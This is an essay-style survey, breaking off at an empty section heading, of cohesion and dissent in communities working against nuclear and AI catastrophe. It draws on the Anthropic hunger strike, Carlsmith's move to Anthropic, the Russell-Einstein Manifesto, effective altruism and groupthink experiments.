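# Shared purpose and internal disagreement in communities concerned with nuclear and AI catastrophe

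## The question and the groups it concerns

Several communities organise to prevent nuclear war or a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Their members agree that the danger is grave but disagree, sometimes for decades, about what to do. Some work inside governments and companies, others protest outside them, and many know one another personally. Psychologists and sociologists have long argued over how such closeness affects a group's judgement, since people who share a purpose may correct one another's mistakes or stop mentioning them.

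In the autumn of 2025, two people with much the same fear went to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, for opposite reasons. On 1 September, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside the company's San Francisco office. He took electrolytes and vitamins but no calories, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). In a statement published on the forum LessWrong as *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* (2025), he called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop what he considered reckless work, do everything in their power to end the race towards more powerful AI, and make the public aware of the danger.

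Joe Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic in November to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. A philosopher by training, he had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. Reichstadter could have agreed with most of what Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Carlsmith put the probability that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits. He wrote that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

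Carlsmith went anyway because he thought a company at the frontier can do useful things that outsiders do less well or cannot do at all. It can study alarming behaviour in the newest models, publish the evidence, set an example to the industry, and support regulation with some credibility. He judged that this good outweighs the harm Anthropic does by adding to the race, though he was "less sure than I'd like to be". He added that one employee's work there may do good even if the company does more harm than good. A reader objected that he had ignored the obvious alternative of working against the company or for an international treaty to restrain all the frontier companies. Carlsmith had partly answered this in his post. He supports restraint, but he thinks that a pause mostly buys time, that someone has to use the time to learn how to make AI safe, and that people inside the companies can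 help to bring a pause about.

### The groups

The first nuclear groups were scientists' associations. Physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the Federation of American Scientists in 1945, and the Pugwash conferences have brought together scientists from rival states since 1957. Mass movements rely on large numbers of supporters. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) had 130 chapters and 25,000 members in the United States by 1958, according to Kelsy Kretschmer's *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements* (2024). The Freeze campaign of the 1980s drew in thousands of people who had never belonged to a peace group. Policy professionals in think tanks, foundations and ministries work on treaties, inspection and crisis communication. Most practise arms control, which means limiting and stabilising arsenals. Campaigners for a ban want disarmament, the abolition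 of the weapons. The best known of these campaigns, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, pressed for the prohibition treaty that 122 states voted to adopt in 2017.

On the AI side, safety researchers study how advanced systems could escape human control and how to prevent it. Effective altruists try to work out where money and careers do the most good, and many have chosen to focus on AI risk. Rationalists, who gather on LessWrong, try to reason well under uncertainty and took up the subject early. Some employees of AI companies also fear the products their companies build. These groups overlap heavily; Carlsmith, for example, belongs to at least three.

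Pause campaigners are somewhat separate from the other groups, and they differ among themselves. Pause AI keeps within the law, while Stop AI practises civil disobedience. Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 with Sam Kirchner, whom he had met through Pause AI. A newer group, Stop the AI Race, organises marches past the companies' offices. Dozens of people joined one in March 2026 to ask chief executives to commit publicly to a conditional pause, as Tara Campbell reported in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (2026).

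AI safety specialists disagree about which of the two men at Anthropic had the better idea. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer asked 17 of them a standard list of questions between March 2023 and February 2024 and found the field more divided than an outsider might infer. When asked what mistakes the community had made, some said it had fed a race by supporting the leading AI companies, while others said it had advocated an unhelpful pause. Interviewees also mentioned insularity and a lack of independent thought. The interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an old and influential safety organisation, was available, so the answers show that some insiders have these complaints but not how common they are.

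### Disagreement over goals and over methods

People who disagree over methods want the same result but expect different actions to bring it about, while people who disagree over goals want different results. The two kinds of disagreement are easy to confuse because people can share a slogan in either case.

People who want to prevent nuclear war and people who want to abolish nuclear weapons have different aims, but they often support the same measures, such as fewer warheads, a test ban and a reliable hotline between capitals. They can disagree about a missile submarine that no enemy can find. An arms controller may welcome it because a country that can retaliate after any attack is under less pressure to fire first in a crisis. An abolitionist wants to get rid of the submarine along with other nuclear weapons, and thinks that making deterrence safer only makes it easier to keep. No study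 of crisis stability would settle that argument unless the two first agreed on what they were trying to achieve.

Kretschmer observes that activists can ignore such deep differences while they all need one basic thing, such as an end to a war or the passage of a law. Once they win it, the differences emerge because members have to choose what to do next. A useful test is therefore to ask who would stop campaigning if the campaign succeeded. While the Freeze was still growing, older peace groups said its success would leave the causes of war untouched.

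The same check shows a possible difference of goals in the Anthropic case. Stop AI's interim leader told KALW that the group wants "a permanent global ban" on artificial superintelligence (*Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, 2025). Carlsmith wants nobody to build it until people understand far better how to do so safely, and he thinks humanity will eventually need advanced AI, or something as capable, to come near its full potential. In his own statement, Reichstadter asks only that the race stop now. He had already left Stop AI over internal disputes, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), so it is unclear whether he wants a permanent ban. But someone who wants a permanent ban and someone who wants a delay could both endorse his statement.

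A narrow demand makes such alliances easier. Stop the AI Race asks the head of every major AI laboratory to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major laboratory credibly does the same. The writer Robin Sloan says in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he joined the group's July march because of that wording and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. The demand is also relevant to Carlsmith's argument. The only justification he accepts for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else would build it anyway, and he doubts that every competitor would stop even if the rest did. Whether they would is a factual question that credible commitments would help settle.

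### Cohesion, exit and voice

Cohesion is the strength of the ties that hold a group together. Social cohesion consists of liking and friendship, and task cohesion consists of commitment to the job. Strangers on a march may have strong task cohesion but no social cohesion, while colleagues who have shared houses and holidays may have both. *The team cohesion-performance relationship* (2021), a meta-analysis of 195 samples, found that task cohesion was more strongly linked to performance than social cohesion was. Brian Mullen and Carolyn Copper reached a similar result in 1994, finding a small link that came largely from commitment to the task, according to UC San Diego's reference page *Team cohesion*. However, a committed team can carry out a bad plan very well, so good performance does not show that members criticize their plans.

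The psychologist Irving Janis used the term "groupthink" for the poor decisions groups make when their members value agreement over testing the alternatives. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, his examples included the failed landing of anti-Castro rebels at the Bay of Pigs and the escalation of the Vietnam War.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that discontented members of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. Loyalty delays exit and so gives voice time to work, and a believable threat to leave makes an objection harder to ignore. Where leaving is easy, the members who care most about quality may leave first, and the organisation then loses their objections. Carlsmith chose voice, but he says he will treat it as a strong reason to leave if the job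 stops him from writing publicly as he wishes.

A departure that looks like voluntary exit may be an expulsion. UnHerd describes Stop AI as the work of two men drawn to direct action that Pause AI did not allow, which sounds as if they chose to leave. But Pause AI's Holly Elmore told Fortune, "I kicked them out" (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). Unlike a voluntary departure, an expulsion is evidence of what a group tolerates.

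### Four questions for any case

Critique is productive when someone voices it, others answer it on its merits, it can change beliefs or plans, and nobody punishes the critic. A reader can check a dispute against each condition and ask whether the criticism changed anything.

Carlsmith published a long criticism of Anthropic before his first day there, after showing the post to its communications staff. They agreed that the company must approve what he publishes about his own work, but that he may write freely on other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. One commenter said that the post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic"; another replied that Carlsmith simply weighed the objections differently. When the critical commenter counted the votes, the comment had 16 marks of disagreement and 3 of agreement, and the post had 6 and 3, so readers were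 not simply defending a friend. None of this changed his decision, and Forethought's page on Carlsmith lists him as working on Claude's constitution. He appears to have suffered little for his criticism so far, though he expects informal pressure on what he says and admits that a salary and company shares could bias his judgement.

Reichstadter suffered much more for his protest. His strike lasted 30 days, according to Futurism. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reports that police booked him into jail over separate protests at OpenAI, for allegedly breaching a judge's order to stay off the premises. Anthropic did not stop developing models, and in March 2026 he was protesting again. Criticism can therefore fail on the third question even when the critic is loud, sincere and willing to suffer.

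### Three views of what closeness does

Janis gave the bluntest statement of the view that cohesion suppresses criticism. The more friendliness and team spirit in a policy-making group, he wrote in *Group think* (1971), "the greater the danger that the independent critical thinking will be replaced by groupthink". He saw this pressure in groups whose members work closely together, share values and face a crisis under intense stress, which is a fair description of many people who work on nuclear or AI risk. If he is right, the closest groups should criticise themselves least, objections should come late and from marginal or former members, and members who object should lose standing or friends. Carlsmith had heard complaints of groupthink and over-confidence at Anthropic, but wrote that he could not assess them from outside.

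Others hold that a shared cause makes criticism safe and useful. A critic who plainly wants what the group wants is hard to dismiss as an enemy, and knows the plan well enough to find its weak points. People who think a mistake could kill everyone also have a very strong reason to want it found. Carlsmith describes something like this at his old team at Open Philanthropy, which tried to explain its views so fully that a thoughtful reader who did not trust the staff could either come to agree or tell them where they were going wrong. A commenter on the hunger strike used the same idea to argue that Anthropic was a better target than a more reckless company, because so many of its employees care about safety and would argue among themselves about the striker at the entrance. If this view is right, people with the strongest ties should criticize each other most often and in the most detail,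 plans should change as a result, and the critics should keep their places in the group.

Closeness by itself may also decide little, and the outcome may depend on norms and organisation. Janis, who can be cited for this view too, thought that a group with properly defined roles and traditions of critical inquiry would probably decide better than any of its members alone. Kretschmer takes a related position in her study of movements, where she regards conflict as inevitable but its damage as avoidable. If this view is right, two equally close groups should differ according to their rules about whether anyone has the job of objecting, who must reply, and what happens to people who persist. Changing those rules should change the criticism even if the friendships stay the same. However, the view can explain any result afterwards, since someone can always blame a failure on bad norms, so it is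 testable only if its holders name the norms in advance.

Silence is the hardest evidence to use in choosing between these views. A quiet meeting suggests fear if cohesion suppresses criticism, but agreement if a shared cause makes criticism safe.

### Why catastrophic risk is a hard case

Unlike most groups, those trying to prevent nuclear or AI catastrophe cannot easily tell whether their plans are working. No AI catastrophe has happened, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Arms controllers can credit the lack of nuclear war to deterrence and treaties, while abolitionists can credit it to luck, and neither side has to concede. Carlsmith similarly argues that researchers working on superintelligence cannot learn by trial and error from the failures that matter most.

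The stakes also make patience difficult. In his statement, Reichstadter calls the situation an emergency and asks people to treat it as one, and in an emergency a request for more discussion sounds like stalling. Yet acting fast on a wrong plan could be fatal too. Kretschmer notes that activists in any movement rarely know which strategy is correct and fear that a wrong choice will waste their one chance. When activists fear that everyone could die, each side in a dispute over methods can mean it literally when it accuses the other of gambling with everyone's lives.

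Opponents may also use a group's internal criticism against it. A lobbyist can quote criticism that a member meant to improve a plan as proof that even believers have doubts. According to Kretschmer, governments have at times infiltrated movements, planted hostile stories and discredited leaders, which gives members some reason to be wary of anyone who sows discord. Such groups can have reasons other than conformity to keep criticism private, and an observer who has only the public record cannot easily tell whether members criticize in private or not at all.

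## How the groups describe themselves

A group's public founding texts and statements of purpose usually make clear what its members have to believe. They also show, sometimes by omission, what members may dispute and whether anyone has a duty to dispute it.

### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto

The best-known founding text of the nuclear groups, *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), grew out of "Man's Peril", a BBC radio talk on 23 December 1954 in which the philosopher Bertrand Russell described the likely results of nuclear war. Russell thought the next step should be an authoritative statement of scientific opinion, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. He drafted one himself, and Albert Einstein signed it days before he died, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Russell–Einstein Manifesto*. The Pugwash conferences later adopted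 the statement as their founding document, and Pugwash publishes it with eleven signatures.

In the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, the signatories said they were speaking "not as members of this or that nation, continent or creed" but as human beings. They asked readers to set aside, rather than give up, their feelings about the struggle between Communism and anti-Communism, and promised to try to avoid words that would appeal more to one side. Most admitted that they were not neutral themselves. Supporters had to believe that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and that no government could achieve its aims through a world war, but they could still disagree about economics, religion and which superpower was worse.

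The signatories were less neutral about methods. They wanted mankind to renounce war itself, and accepted that this would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". They thought a ban on modern weapons would not make war safe, because both sides would start making hydrogen bombs as soon as fighting broke out, and a side that made them would defeat a side that did not. They would still have welcomed an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons, though only as a first step, because it would lower tension and, if each side trusted the other to keep it, reduce the fear of a surprise attack.

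These eleven people could not agree on every phrase. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and Communist, wanted mankind to renounce war "as a means of settling differences between States", which seems to leave out revolutions and civil wars. He also wanted any limits on sovereignty to have everyone's agreement and serve everyone's interests. The American geneticist Hermann Muller insisted that "a general reduction of armaments" must mean a balanced reduction of all armaments at the same time. Both men still signed, and their reservations appear as notes below the signatures in Pugwash's text.

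The Russell-Einstein Manifesto does not make criticism a duty, though its call for scientists to meet and appraise the danger leaves room for disagreement. The signatories also reported that experts' views seemed to depend only on their knowledge, not their politics, and that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". If that was true, it was a good reason to listen to the pessimists, but it also made it easy for anyone who shared their fears to assume that optimists did not know enough.

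### A common demand or a common outlook

Later nuclear campaigns asked for something more specific. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which British activists founded in 1958, and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons both have their goal in their names, and their supporters have to want the weapons gone. The British campaign has also long wanted Britain to disarm whatever other states do, a route that many people who favour abolition reject. The international campaign is a coalition of organisations with their own histories and aims, which mainly share support for the 2017 prohibition treaty. The Federation of American Scientists has a profession in its name but no policy. It now works on science policy well beyond nuclear weapons, and people can agree that scientists should advise governments while disagreeing about which missiles to keep. None of these commitments requires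 supporters to reason or choose a career in a particular way, or to question the goal.

People who sincerely want the same thing may still fail to cooperate. In June 1945, scientists on the American atomic bomb project warned in the Franck Report that "lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" could prevent an effective agreement against nuclear war. Arms Control Wonk's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* quotes the passage. The scientists were writing about states, but a lack of trust can also keep allies in a campaign from cooperating.

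Among the AI groups, PauseAI is the most like these campaigns. It wants governments to agree to halt development of the most powerful systems until people know how to build them safely. Its supporters may worry mainly about extinction, jobs, or the power of a few companies. It is stricter about their conduct, which is why Holly Elmore expelled the founders of Stop AI. A narrow demand also suits a movement that wants more supporters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that AI safety may need a broader base to achieve its goals.

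The Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks for more agreement about the danger. In 2025, its president, Nate Soares, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten can join a march for a pause but cannot agree with that title. Yudkowsky holds his view firmly, but he reached it by changing his mind. He and others founded the institute in 2000, under another name, to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, and he then came to think that such a system could be disastrous.

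LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded in 2009, presents itself as a place where people try to hold more accurate beliefs and achieve their goals more effectively. It does not require users to accept a particular conclusion about AI. Yudkowsky had earlier listed argument among his "twelve virtues of rationality", on the grounds that people who refuse to argue cut themselves off from help and withdraw from a common effort. This comes close to making criticism a duty, which none of the campaigns does when it states its goal.

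People can march together for a shared demand without agreeing about ethics. Those who share an outlook can criticize one another in much more detail, because they have a common vocabulary and common standards of evidence. But they also have more to lose by changing their minds. A person may have chosen a job, a city and a circle of friends partly because of a belief about AI, and would find it hard to conclude that the belief was wrong.

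### Effective altruism as a question

Effective altruists share an outlook, though one of their most widely cited essays, Helen Toner's *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)* (2014), argues that they have no doctrine. Toner compared effective altruism with feminism, secularism and libertarianism. She wrote that each of those answers a question, such as what role the church should play in government, while effective altruism is itself a question: "How can I do the most good, with the resources available to me?"

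Toner drew three practical conclusions. People should avoid calling themselves "effective altruists", because the name is a boast and leads to pointless questions about how much someone has to donate to qualify. They should treat their favourite causes, such as extreme poverty or the welfare of future generations, as best guesses that they would drop if the evidence changed. And they could honestly tell a newcomer with a different cause that they would like to be persuaded. Toner acknowledged that supporters of a movement rarely want to change their minds, but she thought that every aspiring effective altruist did. On her account, being a member includes being open to criticism, and critics who help to answer the question are allies.

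One reader replied that the question comes with a method. According to this reader, effective altruists think that everyone matters about equally and that animals matter to some extent. They are also supposed to compare all the options with an open mind, stay humble about their conclusions, use evidence and reason, and then act. Toner agreed and wrote that she would include these points if she rewrote the essay. She added that she had meant to change how people felt about effective altruism, not to define it formally.

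Impartiality is a moral position, and many thoughtful people reject it. Someone who believes she owes more to her parents or compatriots than to strangers can still ask how to do the most good, but she will weigh the options differently, and other members may think her answer is mistaken. James Fodor made a similar objection in a 2019 essay whose title reversed Toner's. According to Critiques of EA's *Is EA an Ideology?* (2023), he argued that the community favours certain questions, framings and theories, and may therefore overlook other causes. Another critic, after a year in close contact with the movement, wrote in *Is EA a question, or a community based around ideology?* that it had mostly seemed to be a community based on ideology, although many members wished it were a question.

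Toner's essay may still have done some good. A later reviewer thought it described what the movement hopes to be more than what it is. But the reviewer also said it had helped them feel welcome soon after they found the movement, when their guesses often differed greatly from those of people they knew there. They expected this kind of welcome to attract more independent thinkers and make the movement somewhat less cohesive. By attracting people who fit it, a flattering description of a group can become more accurate.

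### AI safety as an epistemic community

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of people with recognised knowledge who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, and ways of judging claims. Peter Haas, who made the idea standard in 1992, was interested in groups that also want to influence policy. Governments are more likely to listen to such people when a problem is technical and officials are unsure what to do. Emanuel Adler described an early nuclear example, in which American scientists and strategists worked out the theory of arms control and helped spread it to the Soviet Union.

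Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, applied the term to AI safety in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published in the journal First Monday in 2024. She wrote it with four colleagues from Princeton: Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. Ahmed told Justin Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that they chose the subject in 2022 because the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting a great deal of money into an already tight-knit community. Some money from his Future Fund went to computer science professors who, in her account, thought of it as just another grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. She remembers asking her co-authors why the study would matter if the community had dissolved by 2023. Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt and the fund closed, but the community grew.

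In this interpretive study, Ahmed and her colleagues first traced the origins of effective altruism, AI safety and the concept of existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). They then examined four activities that, in their view, hold the community together: forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They did not look closely at parallel communities such as AI ethics, whose members concentrate on present harms. Ahmed also worked with these colleagues on a second project, about people who try to align AI systems with human values, according to a notice from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). The Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025) advertised a 2025 talk at which she was due to present preliminary findings from interviews with such people.

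One paper begins with an imaginary undergraduate who studies computer science, joins a student group that reads books such as *Superintelligence*, and finds online forums where people debate how AI will shape the future. These discussions persuade her to work on risks from AI. She takes a job building language models at a technology company and, in her spare time, reads papers on the same forums about making such models safer. The same community has helped her choose a problem, a career and the research she trusts. She can use its forecasts to judge how urgent the problem is and win prize money for working on it, and she may later advise other students.

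Ahmed and her co-authors conclude that this culture "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims". Suppose a forecaster halves her estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. For readers who gave up other careers because of the old estimate, the new one also implies that their sacrifice may have done less good than they thought. This gives them a reason to resist the new estimate that is unrelated to the evidence.

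This is a plausible worry, but the study cannot show how serious it is. Members of any epistemic community share both values and factual beliefs by definition, so finding the two together is expected. The signatories of the Manifesto also combined them when they appealed to everyone's humanity and said that the best-informed people were the gloomiest. Cancer researchers also advise students, read one another's papers and compete for prizes, and they often do this work because they care about patients. To show that AI safety is unusual, a study would have to compare it with a field like cancer research and check whether people in AI safety are slower to give up a factual claim that supports their moral commitments.

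The study also came out of a sympathetic group. Jenna Burrell, who edited the special issue with Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they had gathered papers about power in AI that were "not really finding a home", and that the contributors reviewed one another's work, which Metcalf called a "supportive peer review process". Many earlier reviewers had objected that the papers were too negative about a community or generalised too much about people. The editors thought this showed how little criticism computing researchers would tolerate, and they may have been right. But overgeneralisation is also the most obvious objection to a paper that describes several overlapping groups as one community, and contributors who had all heard that objection before had some reason to discount it.

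### Whether there is a common doctrine

People within AI safety often deny that they share a doctrine, and some evidence supports them. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) write that there is no consensus on what makes a research topic part of the field. They favour a broad definition that covers any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. This includes work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation, as well as on systems that escape human control. An influential 2016 research agenda and a statement by the US AI Safety Institute already use similar definitions, and the two philosophers expect that many researchers would agree with theirs if asked.

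However, Harding and Kirk-Giannini also found that researchers often do not act on such a definition. People in the field tend to describe its goal in terms of catastrophes from future systems, and to treat work on bias or privacy as marginal or separate. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain this by distinguishing the manifest concept, which people think they are using, from the operative concept, which governs how they apply a word. A researcher could sincerely define AI safety as the prevention of harm and still leave a study of biased hiring software off the reading list. AI safety may therefore have a boundary that most of its members recognise, even without an official creed. This supports Ahmed and her co-authors on one point, since members seem to follow an unwritten rule about what matters.

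People inside the boundary may not all think alike. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, presented by sociologists in August 2026, treats AI safety as a space between fields. It maps collaboration in a selection of safety publications and finds that people with mixed credentials link universities to companies. People in such a space could work together without agreeing on much beyond their current experiment. Ahmed has met people like this. She told Hendrix that people wearing effective altruist merchandise would say to her, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community."

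The central fear is older than the forums, and a person can come to it without going through the career advice. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 of a catastrophe in which increasingly capable machines come to dominate people, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts. By 2025, Ahmed was using "epistemic monoculture", a stronger term than "epistemic community", in the title of her talk. Fodor's complaint and Harding and Kirk-Giannini's observations both support the term if it means that people in AI safety tend to ask the same questions and leave out the same topics, but the evidence is against the idea that they all believe the same things.

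### Truth-seeking as an identity

People who pride themselves on seeking the truth have more reason than other activists to welcome criticism. A critic who might look disloyal on a picket line may look like a model member on a forum whose users admire people for changing their minds. LessWrong users criticize the activities that Ahmed and her co-authors describe. In *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game*, one user mocks the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument", by which a newcomer doubles his impact if he recruits two people like himself. The writer points out that if everyone did that, nobody would do the work itself.

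*Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* raises a related worry, that people could come away from the outreach confused and believe its conclusions anyway. Such people defer, meaning that they accept a view because people they trust hold it, not because they have assessed the argument. The paper warns that researchers with a flawed understanding of the risk would produce useless solutions, and that bad arguments would put off machine learning experts. It also sets out a case for worrying less, since people may be able to do useful work without understanding for themselves why AI safety matters. To limit deference, the interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked experts for their own model of the world and told them to avoid relying on other people's opinions.

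The same identity can make people complacent. Someone who thinks "we are the people who want to be proved wrong" may hear an objection, feel pleased at having listened, and change nothing. The critic who found effective altruism more like an ideology noticed how often members cited the phrase "EA is a question". By then it was a slogan that members could repeat without asking the question again. Members may also be more open to some criticisms than others. Someone who argues that an AI catastrophe is half as likely as most members think is giving a new answer to a familiar question, and may get a much longer reply than someone who thinks it is the wrong question or that probabilities are the wrong way to discuss it. A community can therefore reward a lot of dissent without examining its basic assumptions.

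Scientists rely partly on other people to criticise their work, a norm the sociologist Robert Merton called organised scepticism. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examines how well alignment researchers follow norms of this kind. As a pilot for a larger study, Navaie coded ten alignment papers. Nine contained a substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim.

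The sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone. He calculates that, even allowing for chance, no more than about 28 percent of such papers are likely to report an independent check, and concludes that the practice cannot be common. The test is also harsh, because nobody has had time to replicate a new paper, though its authors could have asked outsiders to test the result before publication. A fairer study would look at the same papers a few years later and compare them with papers from other parts of machine learning. Still, the result is what one would expect if researchers found it easier to admit their limits than to submit to an outside check. It also fits the concern in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that people worried about AI built their own intellectual world and, in doing so, got rid of academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths.

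### Written for an audience

All of these groups wrote their descriptions for an audience, so an organisation's public account of itself may omit ties that affect its judgement. One commenter on Toner's essay tries to keep the phrase "effective altruist" out of materials for the general public. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's connection with effective altruism. Members can have innocent reasons for this, such as wanting people to judge the project on its merits.

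A group can also behave better than its founding text requires. The Manifesto did not make criticism a duty, yet the conferences that grew out of it brought together scientists from rival states, who had much to disagree about. The texts show what their writers hoped members would do, but not whether a junior researcher on LessWrong who doubts a senior one will post the objection, or what will happen to her if she does.

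## Experiments on cohesion, conformity and dissent

An experimenter can give a member of a group reasons to doubt its plan and see whether she voices them. Psychologists have compared groups of friends with groups of strangers, told some leaders to announce their preference at the start, and given each member evidence that nobody else had. Much of this work began as a test of Irving Janis's theory of groupthink. The evidence for the theory is mixed, and its best-known claim, that close-knit groups decide badly, has some of the weakest support.

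### Janis's theory step by step

Janis developed the idea of groupthink by comparing four American decisions that had gone badly (the neglect of Pearl Harbor's defences in 1941, the crossing into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs landing and the escalation in Vietnam) with two that had gone well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He later added the Watergate cover-up, which he considered his best example. Aldag and Fuller note in *Beyond Fiasco* (1993) that he chose the name for its echo of George Orwell's "doublethink" and wrote that "the invidiousness is intentional".

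According to the theory, certain conditions make members want agreement more than a good answer. This desire produces symptoms that lead to defective decision-making, which makes a bad outcome more likely.

Janis thought cohesion was the most important condition. He added four faults of organisation: the group has little contact with outsiders, its leader promotes a favourite option, it has no methodical way to compare options, and its members share a background and ideology. He also thought groups were more vulnerable when an outside threat put them under stress and when their self-esteem was low, for example after a recent failure.

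Groupthink has eight symptoms. Members believe that the group cannot fail and is morally right. They explain away warnings and treat opponents as fools or villains. They keep their doubts to themselves, put pressure on anyone who voices one, and mistake the resulting silence for unanimity. Some act as "mindguards" and keep unwelcome information from the others.

The group then makes up to seven mistakes in reaching its decision. It may consider too few options and too few objectives, ignore the risks of its preferred option, and never reconsider the options it rejected. It may also look for too little information, favour information that supports its choice, and make no plan in case that choice fails.

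President Kennedy's meetings about the Bay of Pigs show how this might happen. According to OpenTextBC, he sometimes asked his advisers to vote aloud on a new idea before they had discussed it. An adviser with doubts then had to contradict colleagues who had just committed themselves in front of the president. Kennedy could have avoided this by holding the discussion first, even if his advisers were close friends.

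### The historical cases

The best evidence for the last step in Irving Janis's theory of groupthink, from defective decision-making to bad outcomes, comes from a 1987 study by Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth. They scored how American presidents and their advisers handled 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973, looking for seven defects in decision-making. Crises handled with more of these defects tended to end worse for American interests and to increase international conflict.

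Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues (1992), in *Assessing political group dynamics*, examined the earlier links. They took Janis's seven cases and three others in which he had suspected groupthink. For each case they sorted a set of statements about group behaviour to match a historian's account, then compared the result with the patterns expected from groupthink and from careful deliberation. They agreed with Janis about all seven of his cases, and they also found groupthink in Neville Chamberlain's cabinet, which appeased Nazi Germany. But the officials who ordered two American rescue missions, for the crew of the captured ship Mayaguez in 1975 and for the hostages in Iran in 1980, had shown more signs of vigilance than of groupthink. Both missions cost lives, so a bad result is poor evidence that a group suppressed criticism.

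Tetlock and his colleagues also estimated how strongly each step led to the next. Faults of organisation and procedure were strongly linked to the desire for agreement, the desire for agreement to the symptoms, and the symptoms to the defects. Cohesion and a stressful situation were each only weakly linked to the desire for agreement. Ten cases are very few for a model of this kind. The historians also knew how each case had ended, which may have affected how they described the meetings.

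According to Esser's 1998 review of groupthink research, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Clark McCauley reached a similar conclusion in 1989. Cohesive groups had made all eight decisions he examined, but he classified only six as groupthink, so cohesion is not enough to cause it. He had no loosely knit group for comparison, so his cases cannot show whether cohesion makes groupthink more likely.

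### Cohesion in the laboratory

In the eleven laboratory studies that Esser reviewed, experimenters made groups cohesive by putting friends together, telling strangers that their personalities were compatible, promising a reward to the best group, or having members discuss their similarities and wear group labels. Two teams found that cohesion had no effect, and most of the others found weak or mixed effects.

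In three studies, members of more cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of less cohesive ones. Carrie Leana, for example, gave each member some facts that the others did not have and counted how many came up in discussion. Members of the less cohesive groups kept more facts to themselves. This result fits the belief that a shared cause makes criticism safe, but Leana's groups were deciding which employees to lay off and had no cause in common.

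Directive leadership had a more consistent effect. Four studies supported Janis on this point and a fifth gave mixed results. Groups with directive leaders typically mentioned fewer facts or considered fewer solutions. In Leana's study, groups whose leaders announced a preferred solution early tended to accept it, but their members privately agreed with it less than members of other groups agreed with their own groups' solutions.

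Procedures also mattered, especially in close groups. John Courtright found the least disagreement in cohesive groups that he had instructed to limit their discussion. Callaway and Esser (1984), in *Groupthink*, found that moderately cohesive groups made the best decisions, and that highly cohesive groups without adequate procedures made the worst. But this pattern appeared only after they reclassified the groups by how cohesive the members said they were, so it could be a coincidence and needs a fresh test.

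Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992), tested how cohesion and threat together affect a group's decisions. They gave some groups labels to strengthen members' sense of belonging, and told some groups that if they performed badly, a videotape of their meeting would be shown in training classes. Groups with both cohesion and threat made poor decisions, but so did groups with neither. In a later experiment, threatened groups made better decisions when the researchers gave them an excuse for a possible failure. In Turner's interpretation, members of cohesive groups under threat are trying to protect a favourable view of the group. If so, a movement may become less critical of its own plans when outsiders attack it.

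The kind of cohesion may matter too. In 1993, Paul Bernthal and Chester Insko varied social and task cohesion separately in *Cohesiveness without Groupthink*. Members reported the fewest symptoms of groupthink when they were strongly committed to the task but not to one another. The following year, Brian Mullen and three colleagues pooled nine laboratory studies and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. Their figures suggested that cohesion might worsen decisions when it rests on members' liking for one another and the group is large. The two results are consistent, but neither confirms the other, because Bernthal and Insko relied on members' reports about their own group, and people caught up in groupthink may not recognize it.

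The evidence therefore supports Janis's claims about leaders and procedures much better than his claims about friendship. Close friends may be at greater risk of groupthink if their leader pushes a plan and the group has no procedure for examining it, but the experiments do not show that friendship alone is dangerous. By 2011, researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables, according to *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011).

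### When each member knows something different

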